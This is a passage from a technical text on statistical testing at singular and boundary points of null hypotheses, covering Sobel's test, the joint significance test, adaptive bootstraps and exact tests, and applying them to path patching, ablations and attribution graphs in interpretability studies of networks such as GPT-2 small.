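For a complicated null, the tangent cone can be hard to work out. Drton gives upper and lower bounds on the p-value that need less information. Adding points to a set never increases its distance from the draw, so a set inside the cone is at least as far from the draw as the cone is. Using that set in place of the cone therefore gives a p-value at least as large as the correct one. Using a set that contains the cone gives a p-value no larger than the correct one.

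To bound the p-value from above, we write the null set as the set of outputs of a polynomial map with unrestricted inputs. For example, the curve with a cusp consists of the points $(t^2,t^3)$. The derivatives of the map at an input that produces the true point span a linear subspace inside the tangent cone. If the matrix of derivatives has rank $m$ and there are $k$ parameters, the large-sample p-value is at most the one from a chi-square distribution with $k-m$ degrees of freedom. At the cusp, $t=0$ and both derivatives are zero, so $m=0$ and the bound uses two degrees of freedom.

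To get the lower bound, we write down the polynomials that vanish on the null set, move the origin to the true point and keep only the lowest-degree terms in each. For the cusp, this turns $\mu_2^2=\mu_1^3$ into $\mu_2^2=0$, which holds on the whole horizontal axis. The axis contains the half-line we want and gives a bound with one degree of freedom.

Suppose the statistic at the cusp is 5. The bounds put the p-value between 0.025 and 0.082, and the correct value is 0.054, so a test at the 5% level should not reject the null. The ordinary chi-square rule gives 0.025, which would lead to rejection.

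The upper bound is most useful at crossings. Each line in $\mu_1\mu_2=0$ passes through the origin and lies inside the cone, so the p-value is at most the ordinary one with one degree of freedom. More generally, if a smooth sheet with the full dimension of the null set passes through a singular point, the ordinary test cannot reject a true null there more often than its nominal level in large samples. A half-line does not give this guarantee at its endpoint because it does not continue through that point.

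These bounds hold only in large samples. Drton used the lower-degree terms to find a safe cutoff for a more specific hypothesis, that a hidden cause affects only the first two of several measurements. In simulations with four measurements, the test rejected between 2.1% and 4.8% of true nulls. With eight measurements and a correlation of 0.2 between the first two, it rejected 8.4% with 100 observations, 6.1% with 200 and 4.0% with 500. He tried no correlation weaker than 0.2, and the bound does not cover a correlation of zero, which is a different kind of singular point.

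### When the truth is only near the problem point

It may seem unlikely that two effects in a real network are both exactly zero. But the rejection rate does not jump from 0.25% to 5% as soon as one effect differs from zero. Suppose the second head has no effect and the first has a small effect $a$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts. The null is true, and the true point lies $h=\sqrt{n}\,a/\sigma$ standard errors from the crossing. With independent estimates, the statistic is the smaller of $(Z_1+h)^2$ and $Z_2^2$, so the rejection rate is

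$$0.05\times P(|Z+h|>1.96).$$

The second factor is a probability, so the rate never exceeds 5%, but it can stay well below 5% at some distance from the crossing. We can do a similar calculation for a half-line inside the null set.

| Distance from the problem point, in standard errors | Rejection rate near a crossing | Rejection rate near the end of a half-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
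| 1 | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The error shrinks much faster near the end of a half-line than near a crossing. A sample causes error at the half-line only if it falls beyond the end, but at a crossing it only has to land closer to the wrong line than to the right one.

In the earlier path example, the true point is one standard error from the crossing with 400 prompts. The chi-square rule becomes correct for that network as the number of prompts grows, but with 400 the test rejects the null less than one fifth as often as it should.

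#### Three gene trees

The null hypotheses about evolutionary trees that Mitchell and colleagues studied let us compare such calculations with simulations. Take three species, of which the first two are the closest relatives. Individual genes can have a different family tree from the species, and there are three possible trees. Their probabilities are

$$\left(1-\tfrac23 e^{-t},\ \tfrac13 e^{-t},\ \tfrac13 e^{-t}\right),$$

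where $t\ge 0$ measures the time between the two splits. The data are the numbers of genes with each tree.

In the first of their two models, the null specifies which species are the closest relatives. One tree is at least as probable as each of the other two, which are equally probable. This null set is a line segment that ends where all three probabilities are one third. In the second model, the null is only that some species tree is correct, which gives three segments that meet at that point. A null would have the same form if a language model always answered with one of three names and the claim was that it favours one name and gives the other two equally often.

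They simulated a million data sets for each setting, with 30, 1,000 or 1,000,000 genes. The true value was either at the problem point or one standard error away from it. At the problem point, the chi-square rule gave p-values that were too small in the first model and too large in the second. From the tangent cones, we can calculate that a 5% test rejects about 9.8% of the time in the first model and 1.4% in the second. One standard error away, the chi-square rule was nearly right in the first model but still clearly wrong in the second, even with a million genes. (The true value itself moved closer to the problem point as the number of genes grew, so that it always stayed one standard error away.)

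#### A distribution that changes with the sample size

The theorem approximates the estimation error by a normal draw and the null set by its tangent cone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the first approximation can be accurate in fairly small samples, while the second needs much larger ones. For example, one standard error from the tip of the cusp along its axis, the arms are $n^{-1/4}$ standard errors away from the half-line that replaces them. This distance is 0.32 standard errors with 100 observations and still 0.1 with 10,000.

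Their remedy is to keep the normal draw but measure its distance to the null set itself, magnified by $\sqrt{n}$ and rescaled for the noise. In the first model, the statistic then has approximately the distribution of

$$Z^2+\min(\bar Z,0)^2,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal and $\bar Z$ is an independent normal variable with variance one, whose mean is the number of standard errors between the true value and the endpoint. If the mean is zero, this is the mixture for the cusp. If the mean is large, $\bar Z$ is almost never negative and only the ordinary $\chi^2_1$ variable is left. In the second model, the statistic is the smaller of this quantity and the squared distance to the other two segments. In both models the resulting p-values behaved almost exactly as they should, even with 30 genes.

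Mitchell and colleagues prove only that the new distribution has the same limit as the statistic, so the evidence that it does better in finite samples comes from these simulations. The new distribution also depends on the distance to the problem point, which we can estimate only to within about one standard error. An error of that size can change the rejection rate near a crossing from 0.9% to 2.6%. The normal approximation also fails when one of the three outcomes is very rare, for which Mitchell and colleagues suggest exact tests or simulation from the fitted null model.

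Software for these specialised tests now exists, but Barnhill, Garrote-López and colleagues (2025) write in *Methodological considerations for semialgebraic hypothesis testing with incomplete U-statistics* that empirical studies commonly ignore singular and boundary points because tools are lacking. The software for *NANUQ* (2019), a method that infers how species are related when some have interbred, must also handle a singular point where the probabilities are equal.

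#### Using the largest cutoff

We can avoid estimating the distance by choosing a cutoff large enough for every point in the null set. For two crossing lines this is 3.84, the ordinary cutoff. For a half-line inside the null set it is 5.14, the cutoff at the endpoint, and the test then rejects only 2.3% of the time at points far from the endpoint.

For other shapes, someone has to prove which point needs the largest cutoff. Concordet (2026), in *Nonstandard likelihood-ratio limits under semidefinite rank constraints*, does this for hypotheses that limit the rank of a covariance matrix. When the hypothesis is that a three-by-three matrix has rank at most two, and the noise is equal in all directions, the 5% cutoff is 2.71 if the true rank is two, 0.23 if it is one and zero if it is zero. The 2.71 cutoff is therefore safe at the singular points, and Concordet proves that it is also safe along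 sequences of true values that approach them as the sample grows. When the rank limit is one below full rank, the cutoff from the regular part of the null set is safe for any pattern of noise. When the limit is two or more below full rank and the noise is unequal, nobody has proved that this cutoff is large enough.

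## Testing whether an effect travels along a path

As before, $a$ is the effect of component A on component B, and $b$ is the effect of B on the output. If both effects are linear, the influence that travels through B is their product, $ab$. The null hypothesis $ab=0$ consists of two crossing lines, $a=0$ and $b=0$. For a null set of this shape, the ordinary cutoff of 3.84 is safe but loses power near the crossing.

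Most of the theory comes from mediation analysis, which psychologists and epidemiologists use to ask, for example, whether a therapy raises self-esteem by improving memory. They estimate $a$ by regressing memory on the therapy, estimate $b$ by regressing self-esteem on both memory and the therapy, and multiply the two. A researcher could do the same with a network, using the activations of A and B and the logit difference across many prompts. But the researcher can also measure the path directly, which removes most of the difficulty.

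### Why the variance formula fails when both links are zero

Let $e_a=\hat a-a$ and $e_b=\hat b-b$ be the estimation errors. Then

$$\hat a\hat b-ab = b\,e_a+a\,e_b+e_a e_b.$$

With $n$ prompts, each error has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The first two terms shrink at that rate and the last one shrinks faster, like $1/n$. The usual first-order formula, called the delta method, therefore drops the last term. If the two estimates are independent with variances $\sigma_a^2/n$ and $\sigma_b^2/n$, it gives the product a variance of

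$$\frac{b^2\sigma_a^2+a^2\sigma_b^2}{n}.$$

This works in large samples if at least one effect is nonzero. If both are zero, the formula gives zero and only the term it omits remains. That term is a product of two normal variables, which is not normally distributed however many prompts we use.

In practice, we have to put the estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ into the formula, so it never gives exactly zero. When both effects are zero, the estimated variance averages $2\sigma_a^2\sigma_b^2/n^2$, twice the true variance. It also tends to be largest when the product $\hat a\hat b$ is largest in magnitude, which keeps the test statistic small.

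Sobel's test, from 1982, divides the product by this estimated standard error. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the two estimates divided by their own standard errors, the statistic is

$$z_{\text{Sobel}}=\frac{z_a z_b}{\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}}.$$

The square of the Sobel statistic is the Wald statistic $W$ for $ab=0$. By Glonek's theorem, $W$ is distributed as $\tfrac14\chi^2_1$ when both effects are zero, which gives the 0.009% rejection rate.

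Dufour and colleagues give a short proof for independent estimates. In polar coordinates, $z_a=r\sin\varphi$ and $z_b=r\cos\varphi$, so $W=r^2\sin^2\varphi\cos^2\varphi=\tfrac14 r^2\sin^2 2\varphi$. When $z_a$ and $z_b$ are independent standard normal variables, $\varphi$ is uniformly distributed whatever the value of $r$. The doubled angle $2\varphi$ is also uniform, modulo $2\pi$, so $W$ has the same distribution as $\tfrac14 r^2\sin^2\varphi$, which is $\tfrac14 z_a^2$.

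### Longer chains and parallel paths

An influence can also pass through several components in turn. For a chain of $k$ edges, the effect is a product of $k$ numbers. If all of them are zero and the estimates are independent, the Wald statistic satisfies

$$\frac1W=\frac1{z_1^2}+\dots+\frac1{z_k^2}.$$

Drton and Xiao derive the distribution of $W$ using a randomly moving particle (a Brownian motion). The time the particle takes to first reach height 1 has the same distribution as $1/Z^2$, where $Z$ is standard normal. To reach height $k$, the particle has to climb by 1 a total of $k$ times, so the time it takes is a sum of $k$ independent copies of $1/Z^2$ and has the same distribution as $1/W$. This time is also distributed as $k^2/Z^2$, because it grows with the square of the height, so $W$ is distributed as $\chi^2_1/k^2$.

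For two edges, Glonek's theorem also covers correlated estimates. Drton and Xiao conjectured the result for three or more correlated edges, based on simulations with up to five. Pillai and Meng (2015) proved it in *An unexpected encounter with Cauchy and Lévy* for any number of edges and any pattern of correlation.

If only some edges in the chain are zero, the others act like constants in large samples, and the limit is $\chi^2_1/m^2$, where $m$ is the number of zero edges.

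With several parallel paths, the total influence is a sum of products, $a_1b_1+\dots+a_Jb_J$. This sum can be zero because every path has a zero edge or because the paths cancel. Its gradient is zero only when every edge is zero. We can show that, at that point, the Wald test is conservative for any number of paths if the estimates are independent. If the estimates are also equally precise, a 5% test rejects about 0.024% of the time with two paths, and the rate approaches 0.56% as the number of paths grows.

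### Sobel's test and the joint significance test

There is a simpler way to test a single path. The joint significance test examines each edge separately and rejects $ab=0$ only if both edges are significant, so its p-value is the larger of the two. If the null is true, at least one edge is zero, and the test of that edge rejects at most 5% of the time. This argument holds for correlated estimates and for chains of any length. (With two independent normal estimates, the joint test is also the likelihood ratio test with the ordinary cutoff.)

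Suppose both edges have $z=2.5$. Sobel's statistic is $6.25/\sqrt{12.5}=1.77$, which gives a p-value of 0.077. Each edge has a p-value of 0.012, so the joint test's p-value is also 0.012. At the 5% level, a researcher would report a path with the joint test but not with Sobel's test.

The joint test always has a smaller p-value than Sobel's test, so it finds every path that Sobel's test finds. If $z_b$ is the smaller of the two $z$ values in absolute value, Sobel's statistic is $z_b$ multiplied by $z_a/\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$, which is below 1 in absolute value. The gap is widest when the edges are equally strong, since Sobel's test then requires $z=2.77$ on both instead of 1.96. It is small when one edge is much stronger. With $z$ values of 10 and 2.5, for example, the p-value is 0.015 for Sobel's test and 0.012 for the joint test.

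The table compares the two tests for chains in which the nonzero edges are strong and the estimates are independent.

| Edges in the chain that are zero | Sobel-type Wald test rejects | Joint significance test rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.009% | 0.25% |
| 3 | about 4 times in a billion | 0.0125% |

Statisticians still build on Sobel's test, although there is little reason to prefer it for deciding whether $ab=0$. *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* (2026) extends it to mediators that influence one another in a known order, and notes that it is conservative when both edges are zero.

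The joint test also has little power for weak paths. If both edges have an expected $z$ of 2.5, it detects the path 50% of the time, whereas an ordinary test detects a single effect of that strength 71% of the time. If both have an expected $z$ of 1, it detects the path only 2.9% of the time, which is less than the roughly 5% rate at which it rejects a true null when one edge is strong and the other is absent.

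### Why the bootstrap fails for a product

A researcher who distrusts the variance formula may use the bootstrap, which draws $n$ prompts with replacement from the original $n$, computes new estimates $\hat a^*$ and $\hat b^*$, and repeats this many times. The spread of $\hat a^*\hat b^*$ around $\hat a\hat b$ then estimates the spread of $\hat a\hat b$ around $ab$.

He, Song and Xu (2023), in *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis*, show why this fails when both effects are zero. Let $A=\sqrt n\,\hat a$ and $B=\sqrt n\,\hat b$ be the magnified estimates, and let $A^*=\sqrt n(\hat a^*-\hat a)$ and $B^*=\sqrt n(\hat b^*-\hat b)$ be the magnified bootstrap errors. The quantity whose distribution we want is $n\hat a\hat b=AB$. The bootstrap instead produces

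$$n(\hat a^*\hat b^*-\hat a\hat b)=A^*B^*+A\,B^*+B\,A^*.$$

The term $A^*B^*$ has the right distribution. The other two terms appear because the bootstrap treats $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ as the true effects, when these estimates are typically about one standard error from zero. If the estimates are independent and we scale them to have variance 1, the correct variance is 1, but the bootstrap's variance is $1+A^2+B^2$, which averages 3. The sample size cancels out, so using more prompts does not correct the error.

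#### The adaptive bootstrap

He, Song and Xu repair the bootstrap by changing how it works near the crossing. For each resample, they check the $z$ values of both edges in the original data and in the resample. If any of the four exceeds a threshold in absolute value, they use the ordinary bootstrap value. If none does, they keep only the term $A^*B^*$. Their theory requires the threshold to grow with $n$, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$. They used $2\sqrt n/\ln n$, which is 5.3 for 200 observations and 7.2 for 500.

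He, Song and Xu tested their adaptive bootstrap on simulated data with a yes-or-no exposure, two background variables and either 200 or 500 observations. They set one effect to zero and the other to 0.5, or both to zero, and generated 2,000 data sets for each case. When one effect was 0.5, the adaptive and ordinary bootstraps of the product, Sobel's test and the joint test all had roughly correct error rates. When both effects were zero, only the adaptive bootstrap did, and the other three rejected the null hypothesis too rarely. An ordinary bootstrap of the joint test rejected it too often. He, Song and Xu also give an adaptive version of that bootstrap.

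They then measured power as both effects grew together from zero, and again as the ratio of the effects varied with their product held fixed. The adaptive bootstrap of the product had more power than the ordinary bootstrap, which had more than Sobel's test. The adaptive joint test also had more power than the original joint test.

These simulations leave out the most difficult nulls, because an effect of 0.5 is about 7 standard errors from zero with 200 observations and about 11 with 500. Suppose instead that $a=0$ and $b$ is only three standard errors from zero. With 200 observations, both $z$ values are usually below the threshold of 5.3, so the method mostly uses the distribution for $a=b=0$. Under that distribution, the 5% cutoff for $|z_az_b|$ is 2.18. If $z_b$ is 3, the test rejects whenever $|z_a|$ exceeds about 0.73, which happens almost half of the time. Averaged over the possible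 values of $z_b$, the test rejects this true null roughly a third of the time.

The theory does not rule this out, because it guarantees the right distribution near the crossing only if we know how many standard errors the true effects are from zero. The practical version sets this distance to zero. *Copula Structural Equation Models for Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2025) reuses the method with a fixed threshold of 2. This allows fewer such errors, but He, Song and Xu point out that with a bounded threshold the method becomes the ordinary bootstrap as the sample grows. *Subsampling-based Tests in Mediation Analysis* (2024) proposes another fix, which recomputes the statistic on smaller subsets of the data.

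### A test with exactly the right level

Miles and Chambaz (2021), in *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis*, found a test that rejects exactly 5% of the time at every point of the null set, as long as the estimates are normal and independent. The test divides the range of a $z$ value into 40 intervals, each with probability 2.5% under the standard normal distribution. It rejects when $z_a$ and $z_b$ fall in the same interval, or would if the sign of one were flipped.

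Suppose $a=0$. $z_b$ always lies in one of the intervals, and $z_a$ has a 2.5% chance of landing in that interval and a 2.5% chance of landing in its mirror image, so the test rejects with probability 5% regardless of $b$. The outermost intervals start at 1.96 and −1.96, so the test rejects whenever the joint test does, and it has more power everywhere.

Miles and Chambaz used data from 128 patients with schizophrenia to test whether a cognitive therapy improved self-esteem through working memory. Their test gave a p-value of 0.039, compared with 0.115 for the joint test and 0.256 for Sobel's test.

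However, the test has strange properties. It rejects the null if the $z$ values are 0.03 and 0.05, but not if they are 1.5 and 1.9. Few researchers would accept two edges with almost no measured effect as evidence of a path. The test also rejects at the 4% level but not at the 5% level when the $z$ values are 1.60 and 1.70.

The first of these oddities is unavoidable, because Miles and Chambaz prove that any test with an exact 5% rate over the whole null set must sometimes reject when the estimates are arbitrarily close to that set. They also cite van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2022), who show that the joint test has the most power among tests that never stop rejecting when both $z$ values grow in magnitude. A researcher who wants more power than the joint test provides must therefore accept that stronger evidence on both edges can turn a rejection into a non-rejection.

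As a compromise, Miles and Chambaz suggest not rejecting if either $z$ value is below some minimum in absolute value. For a single test at the 5% level, a minimum of 1.96 makes this the same as the joint test, but the compromise is more useful when there are many tests.

Their method also requires the estimates of $a$ and $b$ to be independent. This holds in large samples for the two regressions of a standard mediation analysis. It may not hold if we measure both edges by ablation on the same prompts, since an unusual prompt could affect both measurements.

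### Scanning thousands of paths

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. A researcher who tests every such pair for a path to the output has to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by 9,504, so each test has a level of about 0.000005.

The joint test becomes even more conservative at such levels. At level $\alpha$, it rejects with probability $\alpha^2$ when both edges are zero and the estimates are independent. For a single test at the 5% level, the false positive rate is thus one twentieth of the nominal level. After the Bonferroni correction, it is only about 1/190,000 of the corrected level. The test also misses nearly all real paths whose edges are both close to zero. If both edges have an expected $z$ of 3, the corrected test detects the path only about 0.4% of the time.

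The loss would be small if most paths had one strong edge, since the joint test then has nearly the right error rate. But a broad scan mostly covers paths in which neither edge has much effect. Geneticists have the same problem when they look for genes or chemical marks on DNA that carry an effect from an exposure to a disease.

Miles and Chambaz repeated a simulation from genetics with 100,000 possible paths, of which 99.8% had two zero edges and the rest had one. At a cutoff of 0.001, the joint test's false positive rate was less than 1% of the nominal rate, while their own test's rate matched it. Other methods estimate how many paths have one or two zero edges and adjust the test accordingly. Dai and colleagues' method had nearly the right false positive rate at cutoffs of 0.001 and 0.0001, but about twice the nominal rate at 0.0000005. Liu and colleagues' method had about 1.5 times the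 nominal rate at 0.001 and about 23 times the nominal rate at 0.0000005.

According to Miles and Chambaz, a weakness of this approach is that there is no single distribution for paths with one zero edge. The other edge may be anywhere from very weak to very strong, and when it is very weak, the path behaves almost as if both edges were zero.

Miles and Chambaz examined 484,613 sites on DNA as possible links between smoking and lung function. When they limited the expected share of false discoveries to 5%, their test and the joint test found the same five sites, although their test had more power in simulations.

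The minimum-size rule can help in a large scan. With 100 tests, we can run each exact test at level 0.0005 and also require both $z$ values to exceed 1.96. The overall 5% limit still holds. When both edges are close to zero, each test rejects only about 0.0025% of the time, but this is 100 times as often as the Bonferroni-corrected joint test.

### Measuring the path directly

In a neural network, we can measure the influence of head A through head B without estimating the two edges separately. Wang and colleagues do this with path patching. They run the network on an original prompt and on a changed one. They then rerun the original prompt with A's output taken from the changed run and every other head held at its original output, and save the input that B receives. Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from A to B that passes through another head. Finally, they run the original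 prompt again with B's saved input and measure how much the logit difference changes.

Each pair of prompts gives one number for the whole path, which can be positive or negative. Wang and colleagues average this number over more than 200 pairs. Because we never multiply separate estimates for the two edges, the null hypothesis that the average is zero is regular, and an ordinary test of a mean applies even if neither edge has an effect.

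Zero is a boundary point for the average absolute change in the loss, the measure reported in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). Searching for paths can create a separate problem, unrelated to singular points. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) searches backwards from the output, first selecting the heads with the largest direct effects on the logits and then looking for the heads that influence those. If the researcher tests the selected paths on the same prompts used to select them, the p-values will be too small. Testing on fresh prompts solves this.

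#### The average of a product is not the product of averages

Path patching also has the advantage of measuring the effect along the whole path directly. Suppose that on half of the prompts A raises B's activation by 1 and B raises the logit difference by 1 per unit, while on the other half both effects are −1. The path raises the logit difference by 1 on every prompt, but a test of the product of the average edge effects would miss it because both averages are zero.

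Both edges can also have nonzero average effects when no influence travels along the path on any prompt. For example, A might affect B only on questions, while B affects the output only on statements. With enough data, the joint test will correctly reject $ab=0$, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that there is a path. The linear models of mediation analysis avoid this by assuming that each effect is the same for every observation, which we cannot take for granted in a neural network.

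Direct measurement gives the correct error rate, but weak paths are still hard to detect. Suppose the two effects vary independently across prompts, each with mean 0.15 and standard deviation 1. With 400 prompts, each edge has an expected $z$ of 3. The path's effect has a mean of 0.0225 and a standard deviation of about 1.02, so its expected $z$ is only 0.44. Raising it to 3 would take about 18,600 prompts. The joint test needs less data here only because it assumes the effects are unrelated across prompts. When a template can generate unlimited prompts, collecting more is safer than relying on that assumption.

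#### Gradient attribution and attribution graphs

Edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching, also contains a product. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes how it multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output score, which measures how strongly the score responds to that activation. But it does this separately for each prompt, where the network determines both numbers exactly. The researcher averages these products over prompts, so the result is an ordinary mean and the null hypothesis that it is zero is regular.

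Méloux and colleagues measured the edges of GPT-2 small by exact patching and found that the standard deviation of the scores across inputs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, which approximates exact patching, it often exceeded the mean. This variation makes the average score less precise but does not make the null hypothesis singular. The approximation can also be biased, so a valid test of the average attribution score is not automatically a valid test of the effect of patching.

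Some methods do multiply edges. They start from an attribution graph, whose nodes are features inside the network and whose edges are the direct effects of one feature on another. *SCAN* (2026) puts the edges in a matrix $A$. Each entry of $A^2$ is then a sum of products over all two-step paths between two nodes, and

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

adds up paths of every length. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for a model that generates images, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses one that weights paths by their length to trace which pieces of a model's input and reasoning influenced others.

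Whether these products have a singular null depends on when we average. The graph in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one fixed prompt, with the network's nonlinear parts frozen at their values on that prompt. Its edges are therefore exact numbers rather than estimates, so they need no statistical test. For a claim about many prompts, we can compute the path strength on each prompt and then average, which gives a regular null as long as the strengths keep their signs. If we instead average the edges over prompts and then multiply, we get a product of estimates, which has all the difficulties at $a=b=0$.

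DifFRACT takes the absolute value of every edge and divides by the total coming into each node, so two paths that cancel in the network add up in the score. A node's influence therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever a path of nonzero edges connects the node to the target, so we would learn very little from testing whether it is greater than zero.

Researchers usually prune these graphs with thresholds instead of tests. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence and the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98%. These thresholds limit how much influence the pruned graph omits, but not how often it includes a path that would disappear on other prompts.

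## Testing whether an ablation has an effect

Path patching reduces a claim about a path to an average that can be positive or negative, so an ordinary test can be used. The same approach works when we ablate a single component, as long as we measure a signed change. But many ablation studies report quantities that cannot be negative, such as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a squared distance or a variance. For these, "no effect" means a value of zero, which is on the boundary of the possible values, and the usual tests can have the wrong error rate or test a different hypothesis from the one intended.

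### A signed average over prompts

Suppose we ablate one head on independently drawn prompts and record the drop in logit difference on each. A t-test divides the average drop by its standard error. The earlier example had 400 prompts, an average drop of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2, so the t-statistic is 3. The test is exact if the drops are normally distributed, and it is accurate in large samples if their variance is finite.

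A sign-flip test does not require the drops to be normally distributed. It gives each drop a random sign, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often the result is at least as far from zero as the real average. The test is exact if, under the null, a drop of any size is as likely as an equally large rise. If the drops average zero but are skewed, the test is only approximately correct.

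Both tests assume independent prompts. Prompts from the same template are similar, so 400 prompts from 20 templates may provide much less information than 400 unrelated ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) ablates learned features in four language models and computes t intervals from groups of prompts instead of individual prompts.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn on a copying task. The model sees four words, then the first three again, and should supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts, then measured their effects on 100 others. On the new prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). Random sets of five heads averaged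 0.029.

A valid test cannot correct a faulty ablation or an unsuitable score. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads' outputs. Its effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a proper ablation, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Huang also used an arithmetic task on which GPT-2 small got every answer wrong. No ablation can lower an accuracy of 0%, so a test of accuracy could not detect damage there, but the log-probability of the right answer can still fall.

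An ablation can have an effect even when the average drop is zero, since it may help on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half. To detect such effects, researchers use discrepancies that cannot cancel across prompts.

### Discrepancies that cannot be negative

Let $D_i$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output distributions on prompt $i$ with and without the ablation. The network is deterministic, so we can calculate $D_i$ exactly. No $D_i$ is negative, so their mean over all prompts is zero only if practically every one of them is zero. Under the null hypothesis, therefore, the ablation never changes the output, and a single prompt with $D_i > 0$ refutes this hypothesis.

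Suppose the divergence averages 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) over 400 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The standard error is then 0.0001 and the t statistic is 10, so the p-value is far below one in a billion. But the first nonzero divergence had already shown that the null was false, and a tiny p-value does not make the effect important. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.001 nats means that the ablation changes the probability of any given next word by at most 2.2 percentage points on average.

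Even an intervention that does nothing can refute this null. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a run that executed all the ablation code without changing anything gave a divergence of 0.0000008 and identical predictions. The likely cause is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, so a researcher should measure the divergence of such a run before interpreting very small divergences.

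The average absolute change in a score has the same problem, because it too is zero only if the score never changes. When the null is true, every term in the average is zero, so the variance is also zero and the t statistic is zero divided by zero. *MATCH* (2026) describes the same degeneracy in a test that compares the losses of two regressions. Both regressions have to be estimated, so under the null the statistic depends on estimation error and has a complicated distribution. Estimation error also matters in an ablation study if we compare two averages instead of making a comparison on each input and averaging the results.

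### The squared distance between mean activations

Suppose we ablate a head and record how 768 activations in a later layer change on each prompt. Let $\delta$ be the vector of average changes, $C$ the covariance matrix of the changes across prompts, and $\hat\delta$ the estimate from $n$ prompts. A researcher may summarise the effect by the squared length $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2$, which is the squared distance between the mean activations with and without the ablation. Its average value is

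$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C)}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(C)$ is the sum of the 768 variances. If each variance is one and we use 1,000 prompts, the estimate averages 0.768 when the true distance is zero.

In large samples, the null distribution is a weighted sum of chi-square variables:

$$n\lVert\hat\delta\rVert^2\ \longrightarrow\ \lambda_1Z_1^2+\lambda_2Z_2^2+\dots+\lambda_{768}Z_{768}^2.$$

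The $Z$s are independent standard normal variables, and the weights are the eigenvalues of $C$, the variances of the changes along its principal directions. If the 768 changes are uncorrelated, every weight is one and the 5% cutoff for the squared distance is 0.83. If they are perfectly correlated, one weight is 768 and the others are zero. The average squared distance is still 0.768, but the cutoff rises to 2.95.

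The usual variance formula gives $4\,\delta^\top C\,\delta/n$, which is zero at the null. If we substitute the estimate for $\delta$ and the changes are uncorrelated, the squared distance is about 14 standard errors above zero when there is no effect, so a normal test would reject the true null every time.

The ordinary chi-square test of $\delta=0$ works for a short list of logits, but it needs the inverse of $C$, and 1,000 prompts are too few to estimate that inverse well in 768 dimensions. For normal data, the exact distribution of the statistic is known. Its mean when $\delta=0$ is about 3,340, while the mean of the chi-square distribution is 768.

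#### Removing the bias

Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, study squared distances between the means of two samples. The standard unbiased estimate leaves out products of an observation with itself. For our vectors of changes, this means averaging the inner product of the changes on two different prompts over all pairs of prompts. The result averages exactly $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Adapted to this case, their variance formula is

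$$\frac4n\,\delta^\top C\,\delta+\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\operatorname{tr}(C^2).$$

At the null, only the second term remains. In the example, the estimate is then centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.039. Its distribution is still not normal in general. We could find a cutoff by estimating the weights $\lambda_j$, but Wei and colleagues note that a permutation test is usually faster and more effective. When each prompt goes through the network with and without the ablation, we can run this test by randomly flipping the sign of each prompt's whole vector of changes. As before, the test is exact if changes in opposite directions are equally likely under the null.

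*Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (Kim and Ramdas, 2020) avoids the weighted sum by splitting the data. We can use half of the prompts to estimate the direction of the change, project the changes from the other half onto that direction, and run a one-sided t-test on the projections. If the true change is zero, the estimated direction is arbitrary and the projections have mean zero. The statistic is therefore approximately normal in large samples, whatever the number of dimensions. The test is less efficient than the best tests designed for high dimensions, by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

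Removing only part of the bias can be misleading. For each block of an image classifier, *Size-Matched Nulls* measures how much more an ablation hurts than a scrambled perturbation of the same size. It squares this difference, subtracts the difference's sampling variance $v$, and replaces negative results with zero, which brings back some of the bias. If the true difference is zero, the corrected square still averages $0.48v$ by our calculation. For the largest of the three MambaVision models, the study reports differences 0.25 times as large as the damage from ablation. Noise alone would produce about 0.22, and the study concludes that 0.25 is indistinguishable from noise.

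Confidence intervals are also difficult near zero. Bei and Navjeevan (2026), in *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy*, prove that no confidence interval can have exactly 95% coverage at every value near a point where the gradient is zero. The reason is again that we cannot estimate precisely enough how far the true value is from that point. They instead construct intervals with at least 95% coverage, which contain every value that a distance-based test fails to reject. For a squared distance, such a test measures how far $\hat\delta$ is from the sphere of vectors with the hypothesised length.

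### Whether the effect varies between seeds or templates

An ablation may have an effect in one trained network and not in another. As before, the null hypothesis is that the true effect has zero variance across training seeds.

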